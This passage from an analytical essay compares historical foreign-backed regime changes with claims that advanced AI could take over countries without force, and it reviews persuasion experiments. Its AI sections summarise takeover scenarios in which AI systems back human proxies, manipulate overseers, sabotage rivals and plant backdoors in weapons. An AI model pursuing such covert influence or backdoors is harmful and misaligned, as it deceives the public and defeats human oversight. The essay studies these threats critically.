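| Austria, 1938 | Almost certainly | Schuschnigg resigned under threat of invasion | Austrian Nazis took over much of the state themselves |
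| Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria, 1944–48 | Almost certainly | The Soviet army protected the Communists | Hungary's Communists improvised, with no fixed Soviet plan |
| Guatemala, 1954 | Very likely | Army officers feared an American invasion | The officers already disliked Árbenz's Communist allies |
| Iran, 1953 | Probably | A foreign plan created the crisis of that week | Iranian soldiers, clerics and crowds finished the coup |
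| Czechoslovakia, 1948 | Possibly | Soviet pressure in 1947 helped to break up the coalition | The Communists already had the police and mass support |
| Serbia, 2000 | Possibly | War and sanctions had weakened Milošević's hold on his officers | Serbs built the opposition and exposed the fraud |
| Chile, 1973 | Uncertain | American policy worsened a crisis that Chileans had also caused | Kissinger said the United States had created the conditions |
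| Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan, 2003–05 | Probably not | The governments were already losing support | Methods learned abroad may have tipped the balance |
| Poland, 1989 | Probably not | Strikes, debt and Soviet reform made the party negotiate | An underground publisher said they could not have done it without foreign money |
| East Germany, 1989 | Very unlikely | The marches grew before West Germany made demands | West German television may have spread the protests |

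Austria, the Baltic states and Crimea would rank much lower if only secret or non-military methods counted, and Iran would probably rank first.

### Divided governments and uncertain armies

Several of the governments that fell were divided or had lost their allies, including Mosaddegh's, Schuschnigg's and Hungary's Smallholder-led government. But governments that survive are often divided too, and historians look harder for division after a collapse. Ukraine's politicians quarrelled from 2014 to 2021 without giving Russia a government it could use.

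The loyalty of the army and police is a better guide to whether a government falls. Guatemala's government in 1954 and Georgia's in 2003 fell when their forces would not defend them, whereas loyal forces saved Mosaddegh on 15 August 1953 and Lukashenko in 2020. This is partly true by definition, because a coup succeeds when soldiers support it. Loyalty helps predict the outcome only if observers can judge it beforehand, and the CIA's analysts misjudged it in Iran two days before Mosaddegh fell.

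### Moldova and Venezuela

Moldova's recent elections are a test of money and propaganda with little force behind them. In October 2024 Moldovans voted on whether to add the goal of joining the European Union to their constitution. Police said a network run by Ilan Shor, a fugitive businessman living in Russia, had sent $39 million to about 138,000 people that autumn. "Yes" won by only about 10,500 votes. The payments reached about 13 times that many people, so they may have come close to changing the result, although nobody knows how many recipients voted as Shor wanted.

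President Maia Sandu won re-election two weeks later, and in September 2025 her pro-European party kept its majority in parliament. Shortly before that vote, the authorities detained dozens of people accused of preparing riots with Russian help, and barred two pro-Russian parties from running. Moldova's voters were deeply divided, but its government was united and its police followed orders. Russia had only about 1,500 troops in the breakaway region of Transnistria and could not easily reinforce them across Ukraine.

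In Venezuela, the United States tried pressure first and then force. In 2019 it recognised the opposition leader Juan Guaidó as president and imposed oil sanctions, but the generals stayed loyal to President Nicolás Maduro. A year later, Venezuelan forces captured two American mercenaries during a failed armed incursion (Denison 2020, *Stay Out of the Regime Change Business*).

The second campaign began in September 2025 with air strikes on boats that American officials said were carrying drugs. Downes and O'Rourke's *The Regime Change Temptation in Venezuela* says that within two months the United States had sent 10,000 troops and at least eight warships to the region. Officials cited in Foreign Affairs' *How to Topple Maduro* (2025) said President Trump had also authorised covert action by the CIA. But the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, reportedly told congressional leaders that removing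 Maduro was not the aim. Downes and O'Rourke predicted that threats and air strikes would probably not make Maduro flee.

They were right about the threats, since Maduro was still in Caracas on 3 January 2026, when American special forces seized him and took him to the United States. Stein (2026) notes in *Regime Change in Venezuela* that many people compared the raid with the invasions of Grenada and Panama. Unlike those invasions, it left the rest of the government in place, and the vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became interim president. In Defense Priorities' *Trump's new imperialism recalls a dark period of U.S.-led regime change* (2026), Downes said the raid might prove to be more a decapitation than a full change of regime.

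By O'Rourke's rule, the American campaign had failed to change the regime by the end of January because the opposition had not taken power. But *U.S. Failed To Install the Pro-US Opposition in Venezuela* (2026), an article critical of the raid, argues that Washington was dictating policy to the remaining government through open economic and military pressure. If the United States wanted obedience, it came much closer to success by using force and threatening to use more.

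## What the cases say about claims that AI could win without fighting

Some writers expect advanced AI to make subversion far more effective than it has been so far, perhaps effective enough to win a conflict or take over a country without an army. In October 2026 Elon Musk predicted that "super persuasive super intelligences" would win over a great many people, possibly including Musk, according to Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*

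### The claim and its premises

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a post on an online forum, argues that an AI with slightly better than human abilities could help someone gain enormous power, because Hitler, Lenin and Napoleon Bonaparte did so with human abilities. In the post's scenario, an AI that wanted power would choose several human proxies, help them try to take over a nation and put more effort into those who made progress.

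AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* is a fictional scenario in which a CEO secretly makes his company's AI systems loyal to him. The AI talks members of a government oversight committee out of seizing more power, writes the CEO's speeches, sabotages his rivals and adjusts what people see on social media. One of his allies wins the American presidency in 2028, and the CEO becomes the real ruler. Members of the project put the chance of something like this at 2 to 20 per cent, assuming that no AI takes over first. The AI in the scenario is superhuman at politics, but Alex Kastner, who wrote it, tentatively thinks the skill of the best human politicians might be enough. The AI would also have to know what everyone involved wanted and coordinate its influence over them all.

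Military writers make a similar claim about states. *Irregular Warfare, Part Two* (Garcia and Giordano, 2026) argues that whoever best manipulates a rival's perceptions and trust "could achieve strategic gains without firing a shot". This claim is weaker because a quarrel between allies would count as a strategic gain. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, worries about autocracies using AI as a strategic adviser, a "virtual Bismarck", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*.

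The full claim, that a state could win a conflict this way, needs four premises:

1. Subversion has decided conflicts by itself.
2. Shortages of skill, labour and information kept it from doing so more often.
3. Advanced AI will end those shortages.
4. The target will not be able to adapt in time.

### Has subversion won by itself?

The cases give the first premise little support. Armies backed all the annexations, and even in Iran in 1953 the plotters needed local soldiers. The original Bismarck bribed French newspapers, but he unified Germany through three wars.

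The forum post's examples also involved armed men. Bonaparte was a general whose soldiers drove out the legislature in 1799. Hitler's attempt to seize power in Munich failed in 1923 when the police fired on his marchers. He became chancellor ten years later because the president appointed him and the army accepted it.

Lenin is the most relevant example because a foreign government helped him. In April 1917 Germany let him travel home from Switzerland, hoping he would weaken Russia's war effort. His party seized the capital that autumn with the help of armed workers, soldiers and sailors, and in March 1918 it made peace on German terms. Few acts of subversion have achieved as much, but nearly three years of war had already worn out the Russian army when he arrived, and Germany still had to resume its advance in February 1918 to get the treaty signed.

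The post's answer is that Lenin failed for years until the war gave him an opportunity, and an AI could also wait, or back many proxies at once. Suppose it backs 50, each with a 2 per cent chance of taking power and a 5 per cent chance of exposing the AI. If the proxies' chances are independent, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one takes power, but a 92 per cent chance that at least one exposes the AI. A proxy who wins may also stop cooperating, as Lenin did when he took Germany's help and then tried to spread revolution there.

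### What earlier operations lacked

Some operations did fall short for the reasons stated in the second premise. Kermit Roosevelt had too little money and too few agents in Iran, and Russia's planners misjudged Ukraine in 2022.

Other campaigns had plenty of skill and labour and still failed. The CIA in Chile in 1970 and the Belarusian opposition in 2006 could not win over the security forces, and Russia's large network in Ukraine did not produce a friendly government before 2022.

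Better information would have helped some of these sponsors. An AI that could read people's private messages might estimate how many of them secretly opposed their government, a number nobody knew in East Germany. It would still have trouble predicting a revolution, because in Timur Kuran's model a small change in one person's willingness to protest can stop a revolution from happening.

Good information would also help the target, because some successes depended partly on bluff or ignorance. False rumours of German troop movements spread in February 1938, and Edvard Beneš was uncertain about Soviet intentions in 1948. A government that used AI to analyse satellite pictures and intercepted messages would be harder to fool.

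AI could also make a sponsor's mistakes worse. The Cipher Brief's *The Next Battlefield Is Perception, Not Territory* warns that analysts may grow too certain when a machine keeps confirming their assumptions about a rival's weakness. Russian planners made a similar mistake in 2022 while relying on human advisers.

### What the persuasion experiments found

The third premise has good support for one skill, persuasion in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, typically spent 14 minutes exchanging messages with an AI or a person, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had helped choose the issues and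 were paid to research them for about eight hours. They moved opinion 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did, and the AI moved it 4.6 points further than they did.

The AI's advantage came largely from how much it said. It made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, by which time the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

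Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to covert influence. Kalla randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. The hidden arguments shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the open conversation by 21. Because people can walk away from an open attempt to persuade them, Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies.

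Campaigns have also had trouble getting people to talk. Tadepalli reports that in the American midterm elections of November 2026, only 1.7 per cent of the voters one campaign targeted replied to its AI text messages. Of those who replied, 10 to 20 per cent continued the conversation for an hour or more. At those rates, a campaign that texted a million voters would have conversations that long with between 1,700 and 3,400 of them. Tadepalli also points out that Republicans paid for about 90 per cent of the AI-generated advertising and did worse than the polls predicted. This is weaker evidence, because many other things affect an election and advertisements don't hold conversations with voters.

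Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, counting the cost of reaching voters, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. Simon (2026) reports these figures in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*. A campaign would save between a quarter and about half of what it spends per persuaded voter.

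### From opinions to a change of government

Someone whose opinion moves from 40 to 53 on a scale risks nothing, but an officer who joins a coup may be executed. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured actions as well as opinions, in two experiments with 14,779 people. In the second, talking to an AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. But the approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the effect on behaviour was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. Subversion has often worked in the same way, by activating existing supporters such as the Austrian Nazis, although signing a petition takes much less courage than occupying a ministry.

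In many of the cases, public opinion did not decide the outcome. Austria's government in 1938 and Hungary's Smallholders in 1945 probably had the support of most voters, but that support could not protect them from a foreign army.

AI persuasion is most likely to decide an outcome when a vote is close. Moldova's 2024 referendum on the European Union would have gone the other way if about 5,300 voters had changed sides, and an AI campaign could plausibly persuade that many. Such a result could change a country's foreign policy without fighting, but its government and army would still be able to resist further demands.

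### Whether the target could adapt

Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, quoted by Qureshi, argues that checks and balances developed over centuries to work at human speed, and that people with vast AI workforces might get round them. Some governments did run out of time. Soviet ultimatums, for example, gave Latvia, Estonia and Romania only hours to answer. But those deadlines were hard to ignore because Soviet troops were already in each country.

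When the pressure lasted for months or years, governments adapted, often by crude means such as arresting organisers, restricting foreign money or closing television channels. A government does not have to outsmart an AI to take these measures, but they can damage the democracy they are meant to defend.

Individuals can adapt too. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans. The models could increase belief in a theory, but later corrections reversed the effect.

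Targets will have AI too. Olejnik (2026), in *Weaponising AI*, expects everyone involved in elections to use such tools soon, so the advantage will go to those who use them best. A state with a long lead would be in a stronger position. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, one company stays three to six months ahead of its American rivals and then persuades the government to shut them down.

### What AI could and could not supply

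The table applies the record to an AI that is better than people at planning and persuasion but does not control weapons.

| What subversion needs | Could AI supply it? | Evidence from the cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap labour | Largely | Russia's FSB expanded its Ukraine section to more than 200 people before the 2022 invasion |
| Speed | Partly, because recruits still need time to trust a stranger | The KGB moved quickly in Prague in 1968 but could not control the results |
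| Tailored messages | Yes, though Simon reports that personalising them added little in a large experiment | Ukrainian generals ignored messages from Russian officers they knew |
| Coordination of many agents | Yes for software, less so for people | Many of Russia's agents in Ukraine froze or disappeared in 2022 |
| Knowledge of rivals' intentions | Partly, through hacking and analysis | Russian leaders expected Ukrainian elites to give in |
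| Troops nearby | No | Russian soldiers seized the Crimean parliament |
| Control of the police | No, unless the police come to depend on it | Czechoslovakia's Communists ran the interior ministry before the 1948 crisis |
| An army unwilling to fight | Only by influencing its officers | Guatemala's officers feared an American invasion |
| Existing grievances | It could find and inflame them more easily than create them | Separatists found few supporters in Odesa and Kherson in 2014 |

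### A better planner and a few frightened people

People ran all the operations in the table, so their failures do not limit what a planner much better than any person could achieve. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues made 318 estimates of how persuasive individual people were, and none exceeded the AI's average. If AI outperforms people at political planning too, the success rate of human plotters will be a poor guide to an AI's.

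Such a planner might not need to persuade the public. Several outcomes depended on a few people, such as Beneš, the Guatemalan commanders at Zacapa and the officer who opened the Bornholmer Straße crossing in Berlin. Leaders who consult an AI every day would have the long conversations with it that most voters refuse. The forum post suggests the heads of AI companies as the first targets. Kalla's experiment provides little evidence about this danger, because it measured ordinary people's views on one policy and did not use a superhuman adviser.

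However, many of the leaders who gave way feared a real army. An AI could exaggerate such a danger or choose the best moment to mention it, but a state with no army to send would have to invent the danger and stop its victims from checking. Bribery and blackmail don't depend on a military threat, so an AI might do better to use them on a few well-placed people. In Gottwald's cabinet, for example, the resignation of one more minister would have brought down the government.

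Other predictions about AI and conquest rely on weapons. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) suggest that a state with the only superintelligence might overwhelm its rivals as the conquistadors did the Aztecs, with weapons such as new kinds of drones and cyberweapons that destroy infrastructure. That would be a victory by force or the threat of it. Even in the AI Futures Project's scenario, the AI hides backdoors in the Pentagon's autonomous weapons, and the executive could probably use those backdoors to stage a coup if politics failed. If someone else secretly controlled a government's weapons or police, that government would be as defenceless as Hungary's Smallholders were after 1945.
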